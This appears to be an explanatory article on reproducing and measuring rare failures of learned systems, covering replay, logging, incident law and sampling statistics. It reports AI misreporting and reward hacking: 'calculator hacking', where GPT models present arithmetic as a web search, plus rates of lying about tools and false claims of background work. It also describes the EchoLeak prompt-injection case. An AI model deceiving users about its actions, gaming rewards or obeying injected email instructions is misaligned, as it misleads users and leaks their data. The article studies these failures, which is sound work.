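# Reproducing rare failures of learned systems before fixing them

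## What counts as reproducing a rare failure, and why do it before a fix?

Reproducing a failure means deliberately making a system go wrong again in the same way. Engineers have long treated this as an early step in any repair. It is harder with learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or reward rather than from hand-written rules. Learned systems such as driving models, game-playing agents and language models can misbehave once in thousands of runs and then behave well for as long as a developer watches.

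One well-measured example is "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a habit that appeared with its language model GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report 35.2 such replies per 100,000 turns of ChatGPT traffic for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. Before looking at that traffic, they had forecast 1.7 per 100,000. To make the forecast, they took recorded conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Although the test used real users' requests, GPT-5.4 showed the failure about twenty times less often than it did in service.

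### Failure, fault and chance

A failure is the unwanted behaviour someone observes. In calculator hacking, it is a reply that presents a calculation as a search. A fault is the cause of a failure, and may lie in the code, the data, the hardware or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. By that classification, the fault lies in training, and a developer would not find it by reading the failed reply.

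Even with the fault in place, the failure comes and goes. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, using a random number generator whose starting number, the seed, fixes its whole sequence of choices. Nondeterminism is the variation in output that remains when the program, inputs and seed are all the same. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes it always take the most likely word, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the output of models on shared servers still varies because of how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests. It also found that a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed gave exactly the same output each time.

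### Three kinds of reproduction

Exact replay means running a system again so that every step matches the original run. A developer can attempt it by holding constant everything that would otherwise vary, as with that local model, or by recording the result of each unpredictable step and returning the same result during the replay. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recording for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a payment system or a file store. Its software saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. Across 20 repetitions of six recorded incidents, no replay diverged from its record. All six used a scripted stand-in for the model, so the result is evidence that the recorder works but doesn't show how a live model would behave. Replaying a record also cannot show whether the model would do the same thing again.

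Whether "every step matches" also depends on what counts as a match. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes four standards: the same printed text, the same changes to a database, the same verdict from an automatic checker, and the same hidden state for whatever program runs next. Two methods of rebuilding failed runs looked very different under a strict comparison, but most of that difference disappeared when the comparison covered only the final database and the checker's verdict. A replay whose wording differs from the original run may therefore be good enough for a developer who wants to know why an agent deleted a record.

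Statistical reproduction requires only that a failure recur at a measurable rate under stated conditions, even if no single run is identical. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures by teams of agents working on web tasks and reran each task three times from the start. The same failure recurred in 67.97% of the reruns, and in all three reruns for 41.42% of the cases. When they replayed the record up to the point of failure and let the agents continue live, the figures rose to 80.78% and 52.43%. These rates overstate how well the method works for rare failures, because the tasks were so hard that 536 of the 600 original runs had failed. They also depend on what counts as the same failure. In one case, three replays of an identical opening produced three different unsupported answers, and the study does not count such runs as reproductions even when the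 broad type of failure is unchanged.

In re-creation, the developer builds a new situation that shares the supposed cause, without using any of the original run, and checks whether the failure appears. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) came close to this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in service, although the conversations were older than the model. The trigger is therefore not peculiar to the people who used GPT-5.1. This success may not carry over to other cases. For the six types of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll tie most closely to tool use, which include calculator hacking, forecasts from WildChat had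 errors about 37 times as large as for the rest.

### Why a failure does not come back

Chance alone can hide a failure, so one good run after a bad one is very weak evidence that anything has changed. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

Other failures depend on a context that nobody recorded. In one of the original runs in the same study, Wikipedia's servers answered an agent's request normally, but during the replay they rejected it with a "too many requests" error. The calculator-hacking forecast probably went wrong in a similar way. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test and live environments, and their main suspicion is that the software they used to sample replies from the model did not match the production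 software. More runs do not help in such cases, because they only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the wrong environment.

The system may also have changed since the failure was reported. Companies replace models and edit the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Calculator hacking was most frequent in GPT-5.1, fell to about 11 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2, and rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. A developer who tried to reproduce a GPT-5.1 complaint on GPT-5.2 could easily have concluded that the problem was going away by itself.

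A failure may not recur because of chance, because the reruns lack some of the original context, or because the system has changed. The first case calls for more attempts, the second for better records, and the third for an archived copy of the old system. The three are hard to tell apart at first because in each of them the reruns succeed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about failures that do appear, noting that a developer who sees one may be unable to tell whether it comes from a real defect, chance, the environment or some mixture of these.

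### What a reproduction is good for

Developers who can produce a failure at will can test explanations of it. Williams and colleagues thought their forecasting errors might come from differences between the old and new conversations, or between the test and live environments. To find out which, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which removed any difference in the conversations. The large errors remained. They estimated that a perfect copy of the live environment would have cut the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

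Reproducing a failure also provides a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. In one of Chawla and Koul's incidents, an agent handling a request worth about $1,000 sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, because the trading tool treated the dollar amount as a number of shares. Their test replays the model's recorded decision but runs the trading tool live. It fails on the original tool and passes once the tool caps the size of a trade. They also tried replaying recorded results for every step, including the tool, but that test failed both before and after the fix because it never ran the repaired code.

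The part being repaired has to run live, and this matters more for learned systems than the trading example suggests. The cap is a mitigation, which limits the harm whatever the cause. A fix is meant to remove the cause, and when the cause is in the model's weights, the model has to run live. Exact replay then covers only the steps that lead up to the model's decision, and the test becomes statistical.

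Developers who don't reproduce a failure before fixing it can mistake a lucky success for a repair. When Luan and colleagues restarted failed tasks without changing anything, 6.90% ended in an accepted answer within three attempts. The rate was 4.29% when they asked the agents to reflect on their mistakes and 3.73% when they added a separate critic. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. No run found the weather data, but after one restart the agents answered 30%, acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted the answer. A developer who had adjusted the agents just before that restart would have credited the adjustment for the success.

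The last use of reproducing a failure is to learn how common it is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Rerunning recorded conversations helps only with failures above a certain frequency, which OpenAI puts at about one in 200,000 messages for its own experiments. Searching deliberately for bad behaviour can find rarer failures, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that such a search reveals where and how a model fails without giving the probability that it will. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for quickly collecting typical examples of a rare behaviour, and none was both efficient and faithful to how the behaviour really occurs. A developer can therefore reproduce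 a failure and still not know whether it happens daily or once a year.

### The debugging tradition

Programmers faced this problem long before machine learning. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied failures in Tandem's fault-tolerant computers and distinguished Bohrbugs from Heisenbugs. Bohrbugs cause a failure every time, so ordinary testing finds them. Heisenbugs disappear when someone investigates them, and Gray noted that the investigation itself may disturb the situation just enough to make the bug vanish. Gray explained that reviews, testing and months of use remove the bugs that always recur and leave those that need a rare condition, such as full storage or two processes acting in an unlucky order. By the time the program restarts, that condition has usually passed. In the error logs of one Tandem component, retrying cleared all but one of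 132 software faults.

From this, Gray developed a way to tolerate Heisenbugs rather than find them, in which each program stops as soon as it detects an error and a backup tries again. He also cited a Tandem study that recommended installing a software fix only if the bug was causing outages, because changes carry risks. This is a reasonable case for leaving rare bugs alone, but it depends on the program detecting its own error, and a model that presents a sum as a search signals no error that could trigger a second try.

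Debugging manuals recommend reproducing a failure before fixing it. In *Make It Fail; Debugging*, the chapter on the second of his nine rules, Agans teaches engineers to build a test that breaks the system consistently. Lecture slides in the University of Washington's *Debugging* (2014) give the reason: "You can't debug what you can't produce". A Slashdot review of Agans's book lists more specific advice, including to look for the uncontrolled condition that makes a failure intermittent, and to stimulate the failure, not simulate it. The second point is useful because an artificial situation can produce a failure that looks right but has a different cause. The rule in *a debugging manifesto* (2022) is "Inspect, don't squash", with an exception for serious incidents in production, where the programmer should limit the damage first and look for the cause afterwards. People disagree about how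 far that exception extends when nobody can reproduce the failure.

### What differs in a learned system

Agans's advice assumes that an uncontrolled condition causes an intermittent failure, and that the failure becomes regular once an engineer controls that condition. A language model that samples its words at random gives varying replies by design. An engineer can fix the random seed to make one bad reply repeat, but this reproduces only that sample and doesn't change the model's tendency to produce such replies.

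Failures of learned systems also rarely trace to a faulty line of code. In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the habit was especially common under a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which was instructed to use playful language. OpenAI had its coding agent compare training outputs that contained the words with outputs that did not, and found a reward signal that scored the outputs with creatures higher. The words had also begun to spread to conversations outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March and mentions fell in GPT-5.4. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, and a search of that model's training examples turned up many goblins. Retiring the personality had removed the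 habit from one setting but left examples of it in the next model's training data. OpenAI then removed the reward signal and filtered the data. This failure was unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for the word "goblin", and most rare failures have no such word to search for.

The goblins also show that a change in training can affect behaviour far from its target, since a reward for one personality altered the others. The larger changes between releases can likewise improve one behaviour while another gets worse. Williams and colleagues found that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, false claims to be working in the background fell from 16.0 to 8.3 per 100,000 turns, while lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8. The two models differ in many ways, so no single change in training explains either figure. But a developer who had retrained the model to stop the false claims, and tested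 only for those, would have concluded that the fix worked and missed the increase in lying about tools.

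## What must be recorded for a failure to be reproduced later?

Developers have to decide what to record before they know what will go wrong, because rerunning a system cannot restore context that nobody saved. Much of the evidence on which details matter comes from studies of bugs in deep learning programs, which build and train many-layered neural networks. These bugs are mostly mistakes in code that people wrote, so they are simpler than unwanted behavior that a model learned in training, but people trying to reproduce them were missing much of the same information.

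### Where the 3% figure comes from

In *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024), Shah, Rahman and Khomh reproduced 148 of 165 bugs, or about 90%. Papers in this field repeat a much lower figure, that only about 3% of deep learning bugs are reproducible. *RepGen* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes 3% as the success rate of attempts to reproduce bugs by hand and credits the figure to their 2024 paper, but that paper mentions it only as someone else's result.

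The figure comes from *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), for which Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues collected 100 bugs as a benchmark for comparing debugging tools. They kept 62 of 1,777 bugs from GitHub (3.5%) and 38 of 1,296 posts from Stack Overflow (2.9%), although the paper's introduction reports 5.3% and 3.34%. Some of the rejected bugs lacked information needed to rerun them, such as library versions or training data. Others were rejected only because they used a version of Python older than 3.6, used a framework other than TensorFlow or Keras, or were not described in English. Some posts were not about machine learning bugs. The 3% is therefore the share of candidates that suited one benchmark, and it does not measure how often a competent attempt at reproduction succeeds.

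The 90% is probably too high. Shah and colleagues chose Stack Overflow questions that included code and had an accepted answer, so somebody had usually understood the problem already. They drew their sample from 568 bugs found this way and the 100 that Morovati and colleagues had already reproduced. How often a developer could reproduce a bug from a new, unanswered report is unknown.

### What helped people reproduce the bugs

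The 165 attempts took about 280 hours of work. When a bug produced an error message, Shah and colleagues compared it with the one in the report. For silent symptoms such as low accuracy, they ran the code several times with different random values to check that the symptom came from the reported bug and not from something they had added.

About 82% of the reports behind the reproduced bugs contained code, but only about 9% of that code ran as posted. To reproduce the bugs, the researchers made ten kinds of edits. Six supplied something missing: generating input data, rebuilding the network from its description, choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the number of passes through the data), adding libraries, obtaining a public dataset and downloading a pretrained model. Three adapted the code to current software: removing obsolete parameters, fixing compiler errors and moving the program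 to a newer version of its framework. The tenth was adding logging to show whether the bug had occurred.

In one case, a user complained that a model's training error never changed. The user did not post the data but said that each input was a row of 80 numbers standing for words, and each target was a number from 1 to 3. Researchers reproduced the bug by filling a table of that shape with random numbers. The description was enough because the fault did not depend on what the words were.

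Reports of the reproduced bugs contained five kinds of useful information: 88% included logs, 82% code, 77% some description of the data, 58% the model's architecture and 48% the hyperparameters. For bugs caused by arrays of the wrong shape or type, 97% included a description of the data. The researchers did not compare these percentages with those for the bugs they failed to reproduce, so the percentages don't show what made the reports successful.

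In a small experiment, 22 developers each tried to reproduce two bugs. Half of them received hints, such as where in the report to find an important detail or which edit to start with. Developers with hints reproduced 95.83% of their bugs and took 24.35% less time than those without, who reproduced 72.91%. Years of experience made no significant difference. Both groups worked from the same reports, and the researchers had already reproduced every bug, so the result shows the value of knowing what to look for. The experiment did not test whether fuller reports would have helped as much.

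Bugs involving graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, were the hardest to reproduce. The researchers reproduced only three, or about 43%, compared with at least 80% for every other type. They suspect that differences in hardware, drivers and other software were to blame. They had searched for GPU bugs partly under the labels "nvidia" and "cuda" (Nvidia's programming system), but their desktop computer had an Intel graphics chip, so some of these bugs may have needed a machine they did not have.

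### Writing the reproducing code automatically

Because much of the work is filling gaps in code, a language model can do some of it. In the 2024 study, Shah and colleagues gave Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, 40 bug reports with their code, and it wrote working reproductions for 25. With hints about useful edits and information, it succeeded on 33.

Their later tool, RepGen, uses a language model to search for the missing details. It first sorts a bug report into symptoms, expected behaviour and steps. It then selects the version of the program the user names or, if the user names none, the last version from before the date of the report. Next it maps the program's modules, classes and methods, and a search agent uses the map to find the code relevant to the bug. The language model uses this material to write a plan and a first script, and to describe what the failure should look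 like, such as the type of error and the wording of the message.

RepGen next checks the script without running it. Conventional software looks for syntax errors, undefined names and missing arguments, while the language model estimates whether the script is relevant and predicts its output. The model revises the script until it passes or runs out of attempts. If the user allows it, RepGen then installs the necessary libraries in a separate environment and runs the script under a time limit. Finally, a language model compares the output with the original report and labels the failure "reproduced" or "not reproduced", giving its evidence and a confidence score.

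Shah and colleagues demonstrate this on a bug in the x-transformers library. The program was supposed to remove the placeholder value −100 from its data before passing the data to a neural network, but it passed on the original data without crashing. RepGen wrote a script that intercepted the network's input and raised an error when the input differed from the cleaned version.

The method reproduced 85 of 106 real bugs from 16 GitHub projects (80.19%), while the best of 24 alternative set-ups with language models reproduced 60.38%. In a study with 27 developers, the method raised the success rate by 23.35% and cut the time by 56.8%. It cannot replace unavailable records, such as a private dataset, an outside service or specialised hardware, and it may guess the wrong program version. Its final verdict can also be wrong because the language model sometimes misreads the output, especially for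 bugs that cause no error message.

The success rate was much lower for *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), which at best reproduced 28% of bugs in agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. Its standard was demanding, since each test had to fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one, and a manual check confirmed 74 of its 75 reproductions. The two tools worked on different bugs under different standards, so the gap between 28% and 80% does not show how much harder harness bugs are to reproduce.

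Rare misbehaviour of a trained model is even harder to reproduce. The x-transformers bug is in a line of code and occurs whenever that line runs on data containing the placeholder, so one run is enough to see it, and invented data works as well as the user's own. Calculator hacking has no such line, and random text would be a poor substitute for the users' conversations. GPT-5.4 showed the behaviour in only about one of every 2,800 turns, so a script that asked the model one suitable question would nearly always fail to reproduce it. The benchmark of Morovati and colleagues covers only bugs in program code, and they remark that people can hardly debug behaviour that a network stores in its weights. RepGen's 80% is good evidence about mistakes in the code around a model, but very little evidence about the behaviour of the model itself.

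### What a record needs

The bug studies still show that library versions are among the details people miss most when they try to rebuild a failed run. Morovati and colleagues often had to guess which versions a program had used from the date its bug was fixed. They cite a finding that almost 26% of TensorFlow's operations changed between versions 1.10 and 2.0. Seeds matter in training because they determine the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its data.

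Records of driving software failures need more than a summary of the outcome. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two accidents that involved the same vehicle and caused similar harm, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A database that stored only the accident type and the injury could file them as the same event, but sensor logs would let an engineer tell them apart.

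Reproducing a language model agent's failure requires the widest record because much of what affects the agent lies outside the model. In the Wikipedia case from Luan and colleagues, a log of only the conversation would not have preserved the servers' first response.

| System | What to record | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Code; exact library versions; hardware and drivers; hyperparameters; all seeds; the data and their order; saved weights; training logs | Restart from the same weights, feed in the same examples in the same order, and compare the results |
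| Driving software | Time-stamped sensor logs; software version, including the weights; the software's outputs and commands | Feed the same scene to the same software and find where its output went wrong |
| Language model or agent | Full prompt, including standing instructions and earlier turns; all tool outputs and errors; tool versions and state; sampling settings, including temperature and seed; exact model version; harness version | Restore the situation just before the failure and run the model from there, once or many times |

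Even a full record does not guarantee exact replay, because of nondeterminism. Some engineers also record a training run's unpredictable steps so they can repeat the run exactly.

### Proposals for incidents with AI agents

Ezell and colleagues propose the most detailed list of what to record for agents. They separate what an incident report should contain from what a developer should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report would include the exact model and system version, the tools the agent used, settings such as temperature and seeds, and the activity log with private details removed.

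Under the proposal, the developer would keep a complete log of every input and output of the model and the surrounding software, the model's written reasoning, and the time of each event. The developer would also record the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it, and log every change in training data, training methods and surrounding code between versions. Users would have to supply some details, because they may be the only people who know which accounts or software an agent could reach on their machines.

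Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft repaired the weakness after researchers reported it. Outsiders cannot tell from the public account whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised the difference and complied anyway. The software around the model also failed to filter the email, and its design is not public. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and documents on the defences before and after the repair to judge whether the repair was adequate. Investigators would have to read the reasoning carefully, because it does not always match the process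 that produced the model's answer.

Ezell and colleagues base their proposed list on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, but do not test it by reconstructing an incident. Recorders such as Chawla and Koul's can collect much of this information automatically, but they do not determine how long it should be kept or who may see it.

### Legal duties to preserve a failed system

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities and then investigate them without delay. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider "shall not perform any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities.

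According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, providers must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit falls to 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and to two days for widespread infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers are allowed to submit an incomplete first report.

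This is fairly weak protection for evidence. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system, but the paragraph does not require it to wait for their permission or save a copy of the old version. It also calls for corrective action, which gives the provider a reason to change the system soon. The wording leaves unclear whether an urgent patch counts as an "investigation". According to Latham & Watkins' summary, the Commission's draft guidance appears to apply the duty more broadly, requiring a provider to give notice of any change during the investigation that could affect the analysis.

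Article 73 is formally in effect, but it may have little practical force until the rules that define high-risk systems also apply. The Act's amended timetable, which appears in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, and Article 73 is not among the listed exceptions. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the dates for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The new dates, in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI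 inside products that other EU laws already regulate.

Even then, this article will cover only serious incidents. A company that finds a rare but minor fault, such as calculator hacking, could retrain the model and delete the old one without breaching it.

### Storage, privacy and withdrawn models

Storage costs depend on how much a system runs, not how often it fails. At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, a company would need to keep about 2,800 turns of conversation for each failure it captured. Keeping a random 1% of the traffic would cut costs but lose about 99% of the failures. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent makes purchases through a user's account.

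A fixed retention period works badly for failures that people notice late. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. A user who discovered after two months that an agent had changed the wrong file might find no record left to replay. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage, and if a failure occurs in one of those accounts, the developer may have only the customer's description.

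Sharing full prompts also raises privacy concerns, since they can contain medical details, passwords or company secrets. Removing these makes a log safer to share, but it also changes the prompt, and a language model may respond differently to the changed version. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose putting the edited log in the incident report and letting investigators request the original. Access can be restricted even inside a company. In 2025, privacy controls limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could examine while looking for faults in its deployed models.

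The model itself may be the hardest item to keep. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to run the same version in the same software environment, if necessary on the developer's premises. If a company withdraws a version and keeps no working copy, a developer can still read the log and replay the recorded outputs, but nobody can measure how often that model would have repeated the failure. Customers who use a model through a company's servers cannot archive it themselves. The company needs to save the production software as well as the weights, or tests of the archived model could have the same mismatch that Williams and colleagues suspected in their forecast.

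## How many attempts does it take to see a rare failure, and to show that it has gone?

After restoring the conditions of a failure, a developer has to decide how many times to run the system. The number depends mainly on how often the failure occurs. Showing that a failure has become rarer takes far more runs than seeing it once, so the number of runs that reproduced a failure can be much too small to check a repair.

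### Seeing the failure once

Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. Then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli apply this formula to software that lives depend on, such as aircraft controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

When the probability p of a failure on each run is 1 in 1,000, a thousand runs give only a 63% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, 0.999^n has to equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 3,000 runs. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is about 3/p. Calculator hacking occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns in service, so a developer would need about 8,500 turns to have that chance of seeing it. The rate was only 1.7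 per 100,000 in the test environment of Williams and colleagues, so a developer there would need about 176,000.

One failure proves that the behaviour is possible but gives only a very rough estimate of how common it is. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, with 95% confidence, a developer needs to see nearly 100 failures. If the system fails once in 1,000 runs on average, that takes nearly 100,000 runs.

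### What a clean test shows

The same algebra gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean runs the failure rate could still be 3%, and lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs.

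Published safety results often need this correction. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation in which a model showed none of the tested misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a misbehaviour rate as high as one in 930.

Now suppose that an agent fails in 1% of runs and a developer installs a patch that does nothing. The probability that the next 100 runs all succeed is 0.99^100, or 37%. The developer needs 299 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%. If the developer instead tests five useless patches with 100 runs each, the chance that at least one passes is 90%.

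The figure of 299 also assumes that the developer knows the old failure rate, which is seldom true of a rare failure. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the true rate was 0.2%, a useless patch would still pass 300 runs without a failure 55% of the time. Running the old and new versions equally often under the same conditions is safer. If the patch does nothing, each failure is equally likely to come from either version, so the chance that five failures all come from the old one is 1 in 32, or about 3%. At a failure rate of 1%, the old version needs about 500 runs to produce five failures.

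### When a patch only halves the rate

Retraining often makes a failure rarer without removing it, and a partial improvement is much harder to detect than a complete fix. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after retraining, and both are small, the standard approximation for the number of runs needed on each version is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)². The two constants give a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If retraining halves the failure rate, each version needs about 47/p₁ runs.

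| Failure rate before the patch | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure | Runs on each version to tell a halved rate from an unchanged one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 35.2 in 100,000 (calculator hacking, GPT-5.4) | 8,500 | 134,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.7 million |

A large chat service collects 134,000 turns quickly, but each one has to be judged, and users encounter the remaining failures in the meantime. For a robot or a car, the runs are the main expense.

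Developers also tend to patch a system just after it has failed several times, which makes the patch look better than it is. A service that handles 1,000 requests a day with a constant failure rate of 1 in 1,000 averages one failure a day, but by chance it will have four or more on about seven days a year. If an engineer installs a useless patch after each of those days, the next day will have one failure or none 74% of the time, an apparent drop of at least three quarters. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The engineer can avoid it by leaving the failures that prompted the patch out of the comparison and measuring the new version against the long-run rate, or against the old version running on the same day.

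### Where the formulas break

All these calculations assume independent runs with a constant failure rate. Rerunning a single prompt is a common way to break this assumption. If one prompt in 1,000 always triggers a failure and the others never do, a test of 3,000 different prompts will probably include one that fails, but 3,000 reruns of one randomly chosen prompt have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing any failure.

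Real models fall between these extremes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful reply when it sampled 10,000 replies to each. Innocent rewording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a developer who has measured the failure rate for one user's prompt knows little about the rate for another user's version of it.

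A failure rate can also change during the test. Butler and Finelli note that if a program's failure rate varies over a mission, testers must estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. An agent that relies on live websites has the same problem.

The worst errors come from tests that do not resemble real use. Suppose a developer had run 10,000 turns in the calculator-hacking test environment. At 1.7 failures per 100,000 turns, there would have been an 84% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 30 failures per 100,000 turns, which is below the true rate in service.

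### Making the failure more common on purpose

Several methods reduce the number of runs by studying the failure where it is common and correcting for the difference. In the oldest, importance sampling, the tester draws outputs from an altered system that fails more often, and weights each failure by its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the altered one. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of runs, estimates the original failure rate. Suppose 1,000 runs of an altered model produce 200 failures, and each of those outputs was 2,000 times as likely as in the original. Each failure then has a weight of 1/2,000, so the weights add up to 0.1 and the estimated failure rate is 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

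Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering. They record a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it to the model's activity as it writes. To keep the steered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' word probabilities or return to the original after the first few words. They choose these settings on a tenth of the requests, then draw 1,000 replies per request and apply the weights. The results matched estimates from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

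Importance sampling is unreliable when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. If the original fails in two ways and the altered model almost never fails in one of them, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high because a single reply has a very large weight. Long replies make this worse because the weight is the product of a probability ratio for each word.

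Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tackle this by retraining the model to make the failure more likely. They penalize moving away from the original model, and relax or strengthen the penalty according to how unstable the importance weights look. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ in their most easily checked setting, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with the retraining included. The estimates were still rough, though. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

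Other methods use only the original model and work in stages. In multilevel splitting, a tester starts with many samples, scores each by how close it comes to failure, discards those below a threshold and copies the rest. The tester then varies the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold, raises the threshold, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions that survive each stage gives the failure probability. If a tenth survive each of six stages, the probability is one in a million. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to half-written replies. They periodically shift the remaining runs toward the openings that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity, and report that this is more efficient than direct sampling.

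### Searching with weaker agents

Importance sampling requires some idea of where the failures are, which is hard to get from a system that almost never fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) got it from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They studied a simulated racing car that could hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that could fall over. They used the failures during training to teach a neural network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process until the agent failed.

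Random testing took about 1,000 episodes to find a failure in the typical car, and the guided search took 5. For the humanoid, random testing took 110,000 episodes and the guided search took 33. The humanoid had trained for 300,000 episodes, so a random test with a 95% chance of finding a fall would have needed more episodes than the training did.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. They chose starting conditions with probability proportional to the square root of the predicted risk, which keeps the estimate's variance low, and weighted the results to correct for that choice. Estimating the true rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. If training removes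 the old kinds of failure and introduces a new one, the predictor will lead testers to try the wrong starting conditions.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying every starting condition that had caused a failure in training. This often beat random testing, but one humanoid agent succeeded from all of those conditions and still fell from other starting positions. A developer who tested a patch only by rechecking past failures would have approved that agent.

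Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for failures both at the start of a simulated run and during it. At each step, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or another aircraft's turn. Its score rises when the system fails and falls when the disturbances are unlikely, so over many runs it moves toward the most probable way for the system to fail. This gives engineers a realistic case to debug, but it doesn't estimate how often the system fails.

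### Measuring a repair that leaves almost no failures

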